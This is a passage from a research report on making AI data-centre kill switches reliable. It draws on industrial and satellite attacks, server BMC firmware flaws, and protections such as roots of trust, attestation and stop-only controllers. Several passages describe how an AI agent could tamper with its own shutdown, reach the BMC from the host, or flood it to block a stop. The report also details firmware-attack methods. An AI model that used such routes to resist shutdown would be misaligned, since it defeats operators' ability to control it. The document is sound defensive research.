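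Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days, but repairing the modems took longer. A factory reset could restore them, and some recovered through updates sent over the satellite. Replacing many others was quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Thousands of the original modems never came back into service. The company later moved the service to new infrastructure.

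The damage spread to customers that Viasat did not know it had. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating in automatic mode throughout. Many of the wind farms had no backup connection. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms by 22 March, while 618 remained cut off. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that it had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April.

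### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Authentication | Separation from other networks | Insider access | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, 2017 | None between workstation and controller; key switch left in "program" | Separate on paper, with a badly configured boundary | Investigators considered it, but the evidence pointed to outsiders | 7 days, then 10 days |
| Polish radio-stop, 2023 | None | Open radio, reachable by anyone in range | Not needed | About 2.5 hours on the first night |
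| US end-of-train link, 2025 advisory | Checksum only | Open radio, reachable by anyone in range | Not needed | No known attack; replacement equipment still to come |
| Texas immobilisers, 2010 | Password | Website open to the internet | Former employee with a colleague's password | Until the dealership reset its passwords |
| KA-SAT, 2022 | VPN login | Management network reachable through the VPN, with weak inner barriers | Viasat considered it; unproven | Days for the network; weeks or more for many modems and wind farms |

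Most of the incidents on this list are wrongful stops, but those are easier to notice than failures to stop, so the list is poor evidence that failures to stop are rare. Investigators learned of Triton only because it malfunctioned, and a better version could be undetected in a safety system that has not yet had to respond to an emergency.

The Polish and American rail links show most clearly why engineers leave emergency channels simple. A stop signal has to work between any radio and any locomotive, in bad weather, when the sender is frightened and in a hurry. Each added check can fail at that moment. If a railway needs its emergency signal 100 times a year and an authentication system wrongly rejects one genuine signal in 1,000, then about once a decade a train will fail to stop when it should. If the only harm from omitting the check is an occasional delay of a few hours, omitting it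 looks sensible.

This calculation changes once somebody wants to stop trains on purpose. Yaniv Mallet of Cylus, which sells rail security, says in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that designers built older rail systems to fail safely, did not see a stopped train as a concern, and had not planned for deliberate stoppages on a large scale. The specification was also public, so that different companies' equipment would work together.

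An emergency button on a factory wall has no password either, but only people in the building can press it, and it usually stops one machine or one production line. In Poland, the stop signal was sent by radio, so people could trigger it from a distance, and trains shared a frequency, so one signal could stop every train in range. A designer can restore some of the factory button's protection without making each stop harder to order, for example by letting many people trigger a small stop and requiring stronger proof for a large one.

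The Texas and KA-SAT systems both had a login, so simplicity explains less about those cases. The damage came from how much a single login could do. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who examined one of the wiped modems, told the journalist Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise a whole network from one point of access. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University argued that Viasat should have verified every command, including those from inside its own network. But Melody Champlin of the security company IronNet warned in the same article that additional controls make a system less accessible, which could leave staff struggling to keep customers connected. In an emergency, the same controls could also delay an operator with a legitimate reason to stop everything at once.

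### How far AI data centres resemble these systems

The KA-SAT attack is the closest match to an attack on an AI data centre. Like Viasat, the data centre's operator has a management network that reaches thousands of machines, and an intruder on that network can send commands that the machines will accept as genuine. The operator may also have hired another company to run part of the network. An engineer who leaves a server's management firmware open to changes creates much the same weakness as leaving a safety controller's key switch in "program", as happened in the Triton attack.

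The refinery's engineers misdiagnosed an unexplained shutdown even though it was the only one they had to investigate. Staff running a large cluster could also easily mistake a tampered management controller for a faulty one, because servers there crash for ordinary reasons every day.

The outage at Enercon's wind turbines illustrates a drawback of dead-man's switches compared with active stops. In its first statement on the outage, published by Evwind, Enercon said the turbines could regulate themselves without the satellite link. If they had needed regular permission over that link to keep turning, the attackers would have taken up to 11 gigawatts of generating capacity offline without sending the turbines any commands. AI chips that need a licence to run would face the same risk. Petrie's proposed licences, which last for days, would outlast a short interruption, but 618 wind farms were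 still cut off after almost four weeks. Chips cut off for that long would have stopped unless someone had delivered new licences by another route.

Other features of the older systems do not carry over to AI. Data centres have much less excuse for weak authentication, because their machines sit in known buildings, connect by cable and can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second. A railway has to replace radios on trains across a whole country to get the same protection. But an AI agent might tamper with its own shutdown mechanism, which a train cannot do, and copies of the agent may keep running elsewhere after it is halted.

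Industrial and AI shutdown systems differ most in how the decision to stop is made. A refinery's safety controllers act without human approval when measurements such as temperature or pressure cross limits that engineers set in advance. No comparable measurement exists for dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Monitoring software can raise an alert, but a person usually has to judge whether it justifies a shutdown, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, and that judgement can be wrong even when the switch works.

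## How has server management firmware been broken?

An order to stop a server may have to go through the baseboard management controller (BMC) on its main board. Researchers have been publishing ways to take over these controllers since at least 2013. Attackers have used one brand of controller to wipe servers' disks. In 2025 the US government confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in firmware used by many server brands.

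### What a BMC can do to its host

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) keeps running after the main processor stops, as long as the server is plugged in, so it can receive the command that turns the rest of the server back on. *BMC&C* (2022), a report by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes the BMC as a full computer with its own power, memory, firmware and network connection.

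According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single BMC login gives access to a server's screen, keyboard and mouse, power controls, firmware updates and text console. The login also gives control of the boot media, so an administrator can start the server from a disk image sent over the network, as if from a USB stick plugged into the machine. Staff use this to repair servers whose operating system no longer starts. An intruder can use it to start the server from their own software, so the security programs on the installed system never run.

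After taking over a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), NVIDIA's security researchers got a command line on the host's operating system without knowing any of its passwords. Secure boot was off on that machine, so unsigned software could start. They also confirmed that they could have turned it off themselves, because the BMC could write directly to the memory chip that held the setting.

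An intruder with this access could lock out administrators and leave a server running after they had ordered it off. The intruder could also turn the server off and keep it off, or watch everything administrators type. The table lists the main findings in order.

| Date | Affected products | Class of flaw | Public exposure figure | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Controllers using IPMI 2.0, from most server makers | Login protocol reveals password hashes; one mode bypasses authentication | 24,650 addresses still revealing hashes in May 2026 | A ransom note on one exposed login page, route unknown |
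| 2019 | Rented bare-metal cloud servers | Malicious firmware survives a change of customer | None | Demonstration only |
| By 2022 | HPE iLO 4 | iLOBleed, a firmware implant | None | Yes, attackers wiped disks |
| 2022–2023 | AMI MegaRAC | Seven flaws, including default credentials and a login bypass | Rough estimates only | None known at disclosure |
| 2025 | AMI MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) | Login bypass | About 1,000 systems | Yes, but no public details |
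| 2025–2026 | Supermicro | Bypass of the signature check on firmware | None | Demonstration only |
| 2025 | Nvidia DGX and HGX GB200, GB300 and B300 | BMC administrator can take over a second controller | None | None recorded |
| 2026 | OpenBMC and seven other implementations | Login bypasses and other protocol errors | About 51,000 devices answering IPMI | Demonstration only |

### A login protocol that gives away password hashes

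Management software has long communicated with BMCs through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a protocol whose current login method dates from 2004. In 2013 the researcher Dan Farmer publicised two serious weaknesses in it. One mode of the protocol let a client bypass authentication. The other weakness (CVE-2013-4786) is that during an ordinary login, the BMC sends the client a hash, a code computed partly from the account's password, before the client has proved who it is. An attacker can't read the password directly from the hash, but can test guesses against it on other computers, where no failed logins will alert the operator.

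Many server management controllers shipped with passwords that anyone could look up. Rapid7 (2013), a security company, listed the factory settings of seven makers' controllers and found that only HP gave each machine a random password. The other six makers each shipped theirs with one standard password.

No patch exists for the hash weakness, because any BMC that follows the specification will reveal the hash. The weakness was still widespread 13 years later. On 6 May 2026 the Israeli company Lava found 36,872 controllers answering IPMI requests from the public internet, and about two-thirds returned a hash, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Lava estimated that it could recover roughly a third of the passwords behind those hashes using public word lists or predictable factory formats.

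Giving every machine its own password has provided limited protection because the passwords are short. To comply with a Californian law, Supermicro, which made most of the controllers that responded to Lava, replaced its shared default password with a separate one printed on each chassis. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that this password is always ten capital letters, which allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Eight graphics processors (GPUs) could try them all in about an hour. Each extra letter multiplies the work by 26, so at the same speed a 12-letter password would take up to four weeks to crack and a 14-letter one up to about 52 years. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

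Lava checked this on two servers at an American GPU rental company whose published policy permits such tests. The researchers recovered both factory passwords. According to BTW Media, they did not log in, and the company later fixed the exposure.

The same survey found one sign of an actual break-in. An exposed HPE login page displayed a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, so somebody had reached the controller and changed its settings. Lava could not confirm the note's claim that the server's data was encrypted.

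### Firmware that stays behind

Replaced firmware is harder to get rid of than a stolen password, which an operator can change after noticing the theft. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated this on bare-metal cloud servers, which are whole physical machines that customers rent one after another. A customer could leave malicious BMC firmware on a server and keep access after the provider had passed the machine to someone else. Wiping the disks between customers does not remove such firmware. Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne, and its *A Historic First* recounts it in a short history of BMC flaws.

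The boundary between cloud customers and the BMC still has flaws. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes one in Ironic, a program that cloud companies use to prepare bare-metal servers. A user with permission to deploy a machine directly through Ironic could also send commands to its BMC, although that permission is not supposed to include control of the hardware.

iLOBleed showed that attackers had learned to use BMC firmware for destruction. HPE calls its controllers Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO, and iLOBleed is an implant that lives in the firmware of the iLO 4 generation. According to Eclypsium's 2022 report, attackers used it to wipe servers' disks completely. When administrators reinstalled the operating system, the implant was still there and could wipe the disks again. It also blocked firmware updates while making them appear to have succeeded, so an administrator who tried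 to remove it by updating would have believed that the update had worked. Eclypsium gives no number of victims.

### One supplier's errors in many brands of server

HPE develops iLO itself, but much of the industry buys its BMC firmware, MegaRAC, from AMI (American Megatrends). Server makers adapt MegaRAC to their own boards and sell the machines to data centres and cloud companies. An error in AMI's code is therefore copied into products sold under many brands, and a buyer may not know that a product contains AMI's code. Eclypsium lists 17 companies that have used MegaRAC, including AMD, Dell, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia. Not every product that uses MegaRAC is vulnerable to every flaw, and Inspur, which is also on the list, said that the 2022 flaws did not affect its machines.

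Data centre operators buy thousands of identical servers so that any machine can take over another's work. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, because an attack that works on one server is likely to work on all of them, and a backup site in another region may have the same firmware.

A fix has to pass through the same chain. AMI corrects its code, each server maker builds the fix into its own version and tests it, and each operator then takes servers out of service to install it. Eclypsium disclosed its first MegaRAC flaws in December 2022, and Nvidia planned to release its update in May 2023.

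Those first flaws came to light because a ransomware gang attacked the server maker Gigabyte and posted stolen files online, including AMI's source code. Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022 and examined the code in case criminals were doing the same. It reported five flaws, including a factory password for an account with complete control of the BMC. Others had mentioned that password publicly as early as 2014.

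In July 2023, Eclypsium's *BMC&C: Lights Out Forever* described two more flaws. One let an outsider get past the login. The other was a developer function that AMI had left switched on in finished products. Together they allowed anyone who could reach the management interface over a network to run any program on the BMC. Eclypsium rated the combination 10, the highest score on the standard severity scale. It built a working attack within hours but had seen no sign of anyone else using one.

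The report describes an attack directly relevant to kill switches, a "shutdown loop" in which an attacker sets the BMC to turn the server off every few seconds and locks administrators out of the management functions. Staff then cannot use the BMC to rescue the server, as they normally would if a machine kept crashing. They might also mistake the shutdowns for a hardware failure, as the Saudi refinery's engineers did. Eclypsium says the flaws made this attack possible but has not reported a case of it.

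NVIDIA's researchers also examined AMI's firmware, found 18 flaws and turned nine of them into working attacks. They were most struck that the firmware lacked two protections found in ordinary operating systems: placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses and refusing to execute data as code. These protections keep a single programming error from immediately giving an attacker control. The firmware also still revealed password hashes in the way Farmer had publicised in 2013.

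### CVE-2024-54085, the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085). It affected Redfish, the management interface designed to replace IPMI.

MegaRAC lets the server's own operating system communicate with the BMC over an internal link, and in some settings it accepts requests from that link without a password. The firmware identified these requests using information in the requests themselves, which an outsider could forge. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability register, classifies it as an authentication bypass by spoofing. An attacker without an account could gain full administrative control.

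The new flaw worked very similarly to the 2023 login bypass, which AMI had patched, and had much the same effect. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* left open whether the earlier patch had been incomplete or a later change elsewhere in the code had caused the new flaw. Either way, an operator who had installed every update since 2023 was exposed again.

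Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on an HPE Cray XD670 server and, by running the firmware in an emulator, on an Asus model. For an ASRock Rack device, it relied on reading the code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* also lists Lenovo among the makers confirmed to be affected. A search of the public internet found roughly 1,000 MegaRAC systems that might be open to attack. The severity score was 10.0 for a system connected directly to the internet and above 9 for one reachable only from a neighbouring network. Putting the BMC on a private network therefore reduced the number of possible attackers but did little to limit the damage an attacker already inside could do.

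AMI released its patch on 11 March, and HPE and Lenovo published updates soon afterwards. Other companies took longer. NetApp (2025), which makes data storage equipment, issued its first notice on 28 March and listed several of its products as affected on 4 April. It still had no fix on 9 April. It advised owners to restrict access to the BMC's network port or unplug it. Unplugging the port keeps intruders out, but it also prevents the operator from turning the machine off remotely.

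When Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March, it knew of no attacks. On 25 June CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw listed there. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. In the MITRE record, CISA rates exploitation as "active" and the impact as "total", and says the attack can be automated.

The public knows almost nothing else about these attacks. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, a news report from the time, reported that no details had been published and that it was unclear who was responsible. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, inferred that Chinese espionage groups were the most likely culprits because several of them had attacked firmware before. The catalogue entry is good evidence that somebody used the flaw successfully,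 but it doesn't show how many servers they reached or whether any of those servers ran AI.

This was the first attack through a BMC to be listed in the official catalogue, but iLOBleed had already wiped disks that way by 2022.

### Supermicro's signature check

A BMC should install new firmware only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. If that check works, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can misuse the BMC for a while but cannot replace its software. Supermicro's check failed repeatedly during 2025.

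The signature covered only certain parts of an update, and the BMC used a list inside the update to identify them. Supermicro's firmware did not check that the list was genuine, so a malicious update could pass the signature check with some of its contents replaced. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), an advisory from Binarly, the security company that investigated the problem, gives a severity of 7.2 and explains that an attacker could trick an administrator into installing such an update. The severity is lower than for the AMI flaw because someone with administrator access has to install the update. The Supermicro flaw is most useful to an attacker for making a temporary intrusion permanent.

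The first flaw of this kind became public in January 2025. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly then bypassed Supermicro's patch, found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and bypassed the next set of patches too. On one board, Binarly's altered code ran whether or not the owner had turned on the hardware root of trust. Supermicro released a third set of patches in January 2026, and Ivanov concluded that these worked.

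He had two reservations. First, Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, so flawed older versions still had a valid signature, and only a separate check prevented someone from reinstalling them. Second, on one of the two boards he examined, Supermicro had put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected environment where the previous check ran, so an attacker who already had full control of the BMC might be able to bypass it.

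### Controllers in AI servers

Nvidia sells complete AI servers, called DGX, and multi-GPU boards, called HGX, that other manufacturers build into their own servers. Some of these systems contain a second management computer, the HGX Management Controller, which manages the GPU board. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337*, a flaw in several recent versions (GB200, GB300 and B300) let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain the same access to this second controller. The flaw has a severity score of 6.7, and CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment, according to Exploit-Intel's *CVE-2025-23337*.

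The flaw is modest on its own because the attacker must first control the BMC. But any of the login bypasses described above could give an attacker that control on a machine vulnerable to it. With two controllers, an operator can stop a GPU board from either one, but a flaw of this type lets an intruder who has captured one controller capture the other.

Nvidia released an update for the management controllers of its DGX and HGX machines in September 2025, according to its *Security Bulletin* (2025). *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*, from heise online, describes another set of patches for both product lines and reports no attacks.

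Companies that run AI clusters have also begun to look for such flaws themselves. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has a "red team" that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. In 2026 Supermicro credited that team with discovering a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware that could let an attacker with administrator privileges permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. In July 2026 it published an advisory on another flaw, rated 8.8 for severity, that let an authorised user run arbitrary code on the BMC (Thomas-Krenn, *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026*, 2026).

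### Why the same failures recur

HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, has followed the subject since Farmer's work in 2013. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, he presented 123 confirmed flaws in eight vendors' products, most of them still unpatched. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* summarises the findings, which help explain why the problem has lasted so long.

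Shared code is one reason, and changing supplier does not necessarily solve it. Google, Intel and other large companies use the open-source firmware OpenBMC, as do Supermicro's newest servers and Nvidia's BlueField network processors. Moore found that a malformed login could make OpenBMC check the user against a default key in its published code instead of the real password, so an attacker could log in as anybody. runZero published its OpenBMC findings in September 2026 (todb, 2026). Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* describes a comparable weakness in an earlier version, OpenBMC 2.9, in which IPMI messages bypassed authentication. Outsiders can find such errors in open code without waiting for a leak, as Eclypsium had to with AMI's code, but one error still affects every product built on it.

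Passwords have remained weak even on very expensive machines. Some of the servers that Moore found held about a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a login page that required no password. Supermicro tried to stop its controllers from revealing password hashes by adding a fixed password to the firmware, but that password gave attackers a new way in. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* explains that a stranger could use the password-change function in Cisco's controller to set a new password for any account, including an administrator's.

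BMCs often end up on the public internet by accident. On many servers, the BMC shares a single network port with the main system. If the BMC loses its settings, it may request a new address on whatever network that port is connected to, and the operator may not realise it is now reachable from outside. Keeping a BMC on a private network makes it harder to reach but doesn't fix its configuration. In runZero's sample of its customers' internal networks, an intruder could enter about 12% of BMCs without cracking a password, and the newly discovered flaws raised that share to about a third.

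Patching is slow partly because of the supply chain and partly because an update takes the server out of service. A large training job may occupy thousands of servers, so the operator has to interrupt the job or leave a known flaw in place until it finishes. AI companies compete on how quickly they can train models, so they are tempted to wait.

Security software on the host generally cannot detect an implant in the firmware. Removing the implant may take special tools and even soldering, according to Eclypsium's 2023 report. The attacker also controls the BMC that the operator would normally query for its firmware version, and iLOBleed exploited this. Operators therefore need an independent way to check a BMC if they suspect it has been compromised or want to know whether a stop order sent through it will work.

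### What public counts cannot show about AI clusters

Published figures for exposed controllers vary widely. Lava counted 36,872 in May 2026, while Moore's DEF CON talk gave about 51,000 devices answering IPMI. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, which reports runZero's findings from that same August, gives 86,000 BMCs on the internet. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, a programme of conference talks, mentions password hashes from 75% of 140,000 scanned targets.

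These numbers do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Lava searched an existing index of internet devices for IPMI, whereas Moore combined such an index with his own scan. A BMC can also be exposed through its web page without answering IPMI. Because of these differences, a rise from one company's figure to another's is not evidence of a trend.

BTW Media points out that Lava counted internet addresses at one moment, and that an address is not the same as a server, a data centre or a customer. The total also doesn't distinguish an eight-GPU machine from an old office server. The two GPU servers that Lava tested and the ones that Moore described show that some AI hardware is exposed, but we can't estimate what share of it from two examples and an anecdote.

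The largest AI clusters may hardly appear in these counts, because an internet scan misses BMCs kept on a private network, even if every one of them has an old flaw and a factory password. runZero's internal figures are more relevant, but they cover only organisations that chose to use its scanner, and the published summaries do not separate AI developers from banks or universities. An outsider also cannot tell from a scan whether an AI agent running on a server could reach that server's BMC through the internal link between them. Moore found that on some machines, anyone with full control of the host's operating system can send commands to its BMC without a separate password. An agent that gained administrator rights on such a machine would therefore have access to the controller that its operator relies on to turn it off.

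## How can the management path of an AI server be protected?

A stop order passes through several systems before it reaches the server, so securing the BMC alone does not guarantee that an operator can stop an AI agent.

### One power-off order, from operator to server

Suppose an engineer wants to turn off one server through its BMC because an agent on it is attacking other machines.

The first check is on the engineer's identity. Most BMCs do not connect to the systems companies use to manage staff accounts, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, an account of June 2023 guidance. A departing employee's BMC password may therefore still work after the company closes their account. NSA and CISA advise operators to replace factory passwords as soon as possible and to give each administrator a separate account where the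 BMC allows it. Operators can also put a gateway in front of the BMCs. Staff log in to the gateway with their company account and a physical security key, and only the gateway holds the BMCs' passwords.

The gateway then becomes a very valuable target. Google says in a description of its server hardware, last updated in September 2024, that administrative actions need more than one person's approval, so an attacker with a single stolen account cannot do serious damage. For stop orders, an operator might require a second approver only when the order affects more than a certain number of servers, since waiting for approval would delay an emergency stop.

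The order then crosses the network, where NSA and CISA recommend using a virtual local area network (VLAN) to separate BMC traffic from other traffic on the same equipment. They also advise operators to limit which machines may contact a BMC and to block its internet access except to download updates. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) gives similar advice. But a VLAN is only a setting in the network switches, so anyone who controls the switches can undo it. Separate cables and switches remove that weakness but cost more.

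BMCs also need protection from one another. Eclypsium warns that an attacker who takes control of one could spread across the management network and force thousands of servers into reboot cycles that staff can only interrupt by hand. A BMC rarely has a reason to contact another BMC, so the switches can block that traffic.

An attacker may still be able to send commands over an isolated network, as happened in the Viasat attack, so the BMC needs to authenticate each command. On Google's own boards, the BMC accepts only two network protocols while the machine is on: TLS, which also secures web traffic, and ALTS, Google's equivalent for its internal services. Both can let each side prove its identity, and both prevent an eavesdropper from altering or resending messages. They do not help if the login check behind them is faulty, as it was in AMI's MegaRAC.

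The BMC has to carry out the order once it arrives, but an intruder's firmware could ignore it. Something else therefore has to check the BMC's software, because the BMC cannot reliably check its own.

Finally, the engineer needs to confirm that the server has stopped. The BMC normally reports this, but a compromised BMC could report "off" while the server keeps running, much as iLOBleed faked successful updates. Equipment that the BMC does not control, such as an electricity meter, provides better evidence. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection of computing activity, and data centres already meter their consumption. However, a 10-kilowatt server accounts for only 0.01% of the load at a 100-megawatt site, so ordinary fluctuations would hide its shutdown. The operator therefore needs a meter on the rack or the individual outlet. The engineer also has to prevent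 the scheduler from restarting the job on another machine.

Operators can do most of this with servers they already own. NSA and CISA also suggest checking for BMC updates every month or quarter and installing them during planned maintenance. Some security tools can copy a BMC's firmware for inspection, which the agencies recommend doing on a schedule. They advise operators to patch and lock down even unused BMCs, because someone may connect one by accident. NVIDIA adds that security teams should monitor BMC logins and configuration changes, and press suppliers for the memory protections that its researchers found missing.

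### Protect, detect and recover

The main reference for firmware security is NIST's Special Publication 800-193, finalized in May 2018. It covers the "platform", the hardware and firmware that a computer needs to start and run. The public draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), sets three requirements for each device on the platform.

- **Protect:** The device accepts new firmware only with a valid signature, and nobody can write to its firmware memory by another route. The one exception is an update by someone physically at the machine.
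- **Detect:** A root of trust checks the stored firmware before it runs, in case the protection has failed.
- **Recover:** The device can restore genuine firmware after an attack, from a copy that the attack on the running firmware could not also corrupt.

The draft applies the same duties to important settings. Genuine firmware offers little protection if an intruder has added an administrator account, so the device must also be able to return to its factory settings. On a BMC, this may restore the factory password, which the operator must change again.

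Regenscheid distinguishes between authentic and authorised updates. A signature shows that the manufacturer made the firmware, while authorisation shows that the machine's owner wants it installed. An agent that took control of a server could try to install authentic but unauthorised firmware that suited its purposes, such as an old version with a known flaw.

A platform counts as "Protected" if every device it needs to start and work meets the protection rules, and as "Recoverable" if all those devices can detect and repair corruption. A "Resilient" platform does both. A server with an excellent BMC can therefore fail to qualify as "Resilient" because of weak firmware in a network card. AMI's summary of the final version lists the same three levels.

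### A separate chip that checks the BMC

Google's servers have a root-of-trust chip called Titan between the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the memory that stores the BMC's firmware. In a typical design of this kind, the root-of-trust chip starts first, from built-in code, and keeps the BMC from starting until it has checked the firmware's signature with a public key it already holds. If the check fails, the chip restores a good copy of the firmware and checks again.

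The chip has to work even if the rest of the board is faulty or compromised, so Google gives Titan its own power components and reset signals. Google says its latest boards can rebuild all of a machine's firmware from one working Titan chip.

Designers have to decide what happens when the check fails and no good copy is available. Keeping the BMC off while the server runs would remove the operator's usual way of stopping it. If the server stopped too, one corrupted memory chip would cause a wrongful stop, and an attacker who could corrupt many chips could stop a whole cluster. The NIST draft says that a device unable to repair itself may alert an administrator, refuse to operate so that the platform does not start, or do both. Google can accept losing a machine this way because its services continue on nearby machines. A training job spread over thousands of servers is usually disrupted more,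 because losing one server may force the others to go back to the last saved copy of the model.

Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* describes a root-of-trust chip that also controls the order in which a server board's parts receive power. The company claims this makes the chip impossible to bypass. Such a chip could turn off a server whose BMC had failed its check, but it would also be one more override path to defend.

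### Preventing a return to old firmware

Old firmware with a known flaw usually keeps its valid signature, which was one of Ivanov's concerns about Supermicro. The usual way to prevent its reinstallation is to store a minimum version number in memory that can only count upwards, so that the device refuses anything older, even if it is validly signed. Google's Titan chips can also revoke versions, which guards against staff reinstalling buggy firmware by mistake.

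Operators sometimes have a good reason to return to older firmware, for example when an update breaks the BMC. The NIST draft allows this if the device has controls against misuse, and suggests requiring someone to be present at the machine. Visiting each machine is slow for an operator with 10,000 servers. The operator can reduce the risk of being stuck with a broken update by installing it on a few servers first and raising the minimum version only after it has worked there for some time.

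The recovery copy of the firmware needs the same treatment. Regenscheid warns that restoring a vulnerable version may start a cycle of attack and recovery. Restoring it can also erase evidence of how the intruder got in, so he recommends saving the altered firmware first where possible.

### Asking a device to prove what it is running

A root of trust checks firmware inside one machine, but an operator needs attestation to check thousands of servers remotely. Devices inside servers increasingly provide attestation through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF.

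The checker requests the device's certificates, which link its public key to its manufacturer, and then sends a nonce. The device replies with measurements, usually hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the nonce. A valid signature shows that the reply is new and comes from a device that holds the matching private key. The checker still has to compare the measurements with a list of approved values, because a device running bad firmware can sign an accurate report of it.

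SPDM has lacked a standard way for operators to assign devices identities in place of those that manufacturers install, so operators have needed a different method for each supplier. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs, lists a talk by Google and AMD engineers on a specification to fill this gap. The specification works through supplier-defined messages for now, and its developers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. An operator could then confirm that a BMC is both a genuine product and one it has enrolled itself.

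BMC firmware also comes as one large signed image, and attestation covers it only as a whole. In another talk on the programme, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose measuring each software package inside the image separately. If researchers found a flaw in one package, the operator could then find every server that still had the flawed package.

The best-known kind of attestation does not necessarily cover the BMC. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip in many servers that stores measurements of the software that started the main system. NSA and CISA list TPM attestation among the tools that do not work against a compromised BMC, and warn that a server with a TPM may collect no data on the BMC's integrity. They advise moving sensitive work to hardware that checks the firmware of both the BMC and the main system.

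### OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenBMC

Many of these parts once had designs that only their makers could examine, but three open projects now publish theirs. OpenTitan is a design for a separate root-of-trust chip. Caliptra is a root of trust that manufacturers build into their own processors. OpenBMC is software that runs on the BMC, so a root of trust has to check it.

OpenTitan reached commercial Chromebooks by March 2026, in a chip made by Nuvoton. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) says the company was also working to bring it to its data centres and should finish later that year. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the design, repeated that schedule. Google runs more than 40,000 tests on the design every night and says they cover over 90% of it.

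Caliptra's status is harder to establish. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. According to its specification, published by CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, claims "broad adoption" but gives no number of chips or products. Version 2.1 added recovery functions to the first version's identity and measurement functions, and developers are already presenting version 2.2.

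Caliptra's size should not be an obstacle to using it. Bryankel puts the complete system at about 1.6 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that would be under 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Google notes that an attacker with physical access can tamper with the relatively slow link between an external root of trust and the memory it checks. Building the root of trust into the processor it protects also makes this attack much harder.

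OpenBMC is already in wide use, but as runZero's findings showed, publishing the code does not by itself keep strangers from logging in.

### A channel that can only stop the server

The damage an attacker can do through a captured channel depends on which functions the channel allows. Besides the powers already described, a BMC can set voltages high enough to destroy the hardware, according to Eclypsium. An operator who only wants to stop a server needs none of these powers.

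The easiest way to reduce a channel's authority is to restrict accounts, for example by giving the emergency team a login that can only turn servers off. But an attacker who bypasses the login still gets full control. Restrictions in software also tend to leave other routes open. For instance, a password on the server's start-up settings would have blocked only one of the two ways NVIDIA's researchers could turn off secure boot.

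A relay in front of the BMC gives somewhat better protection. For servers with another company's board design, Google relays management traffic through a separate processor so that Google does not depend on that company's login system. An operator could set up a relay that passes on only power-off commands from the emergency team. Anyone who got behind the relay would still reach an ordinary BMC with all its functions.

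The strongest protection is a small, separate controller with very few connections. It could have a single wire to the server's power supply and no link to the server's memory, disks or firmware. It would accept only a signed order that names the server and contains a nonce. After cutting the power, it would keep the server off until an authorised person released it, since a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) might otherwise turn the server back on.

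The code in such a controller could be short enough to test thoroughly and store in permanent memory, which would also remove the upgrade channel. The NIST draft points out that nobody can fix a flaw in permanent code after the device leaves the factory. This drawback is easier to accept for a few hundred lines of code than for a whole BMC.

An attacker who captured this channel could still stop servers or block a stop. If a cluster of 10,000 GPUs saves its progress every hour, a wrongful stop at a random moment loses about 5,000 GPU-hours of work on average, plus the time to restart. If the attacker kept sending stop orders, the operator would need to replace the signing key or disconnect the channel, and would have no second switch until then.

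### When the server attacks its own BMC

Most advice on BMC security assumes the attacker comes in over the management network. An AI agent would more likely start on the server and try to reach the BMC through the internal link between them. Customers who rent whole machines pose a similar threat, which Eclypsium demonstrated with Cloudborne and which Google guards against.

The NIST draft requires a device's firmware to treat everything it receives from the main system as untrusted, and software on the main system must not be able to interfere with the root of trust. The draft also covers attacks that merely prevent protected firmware from running. An agent could block a stop order without taking over the BMC if it could keep the BMC too busy to respond.

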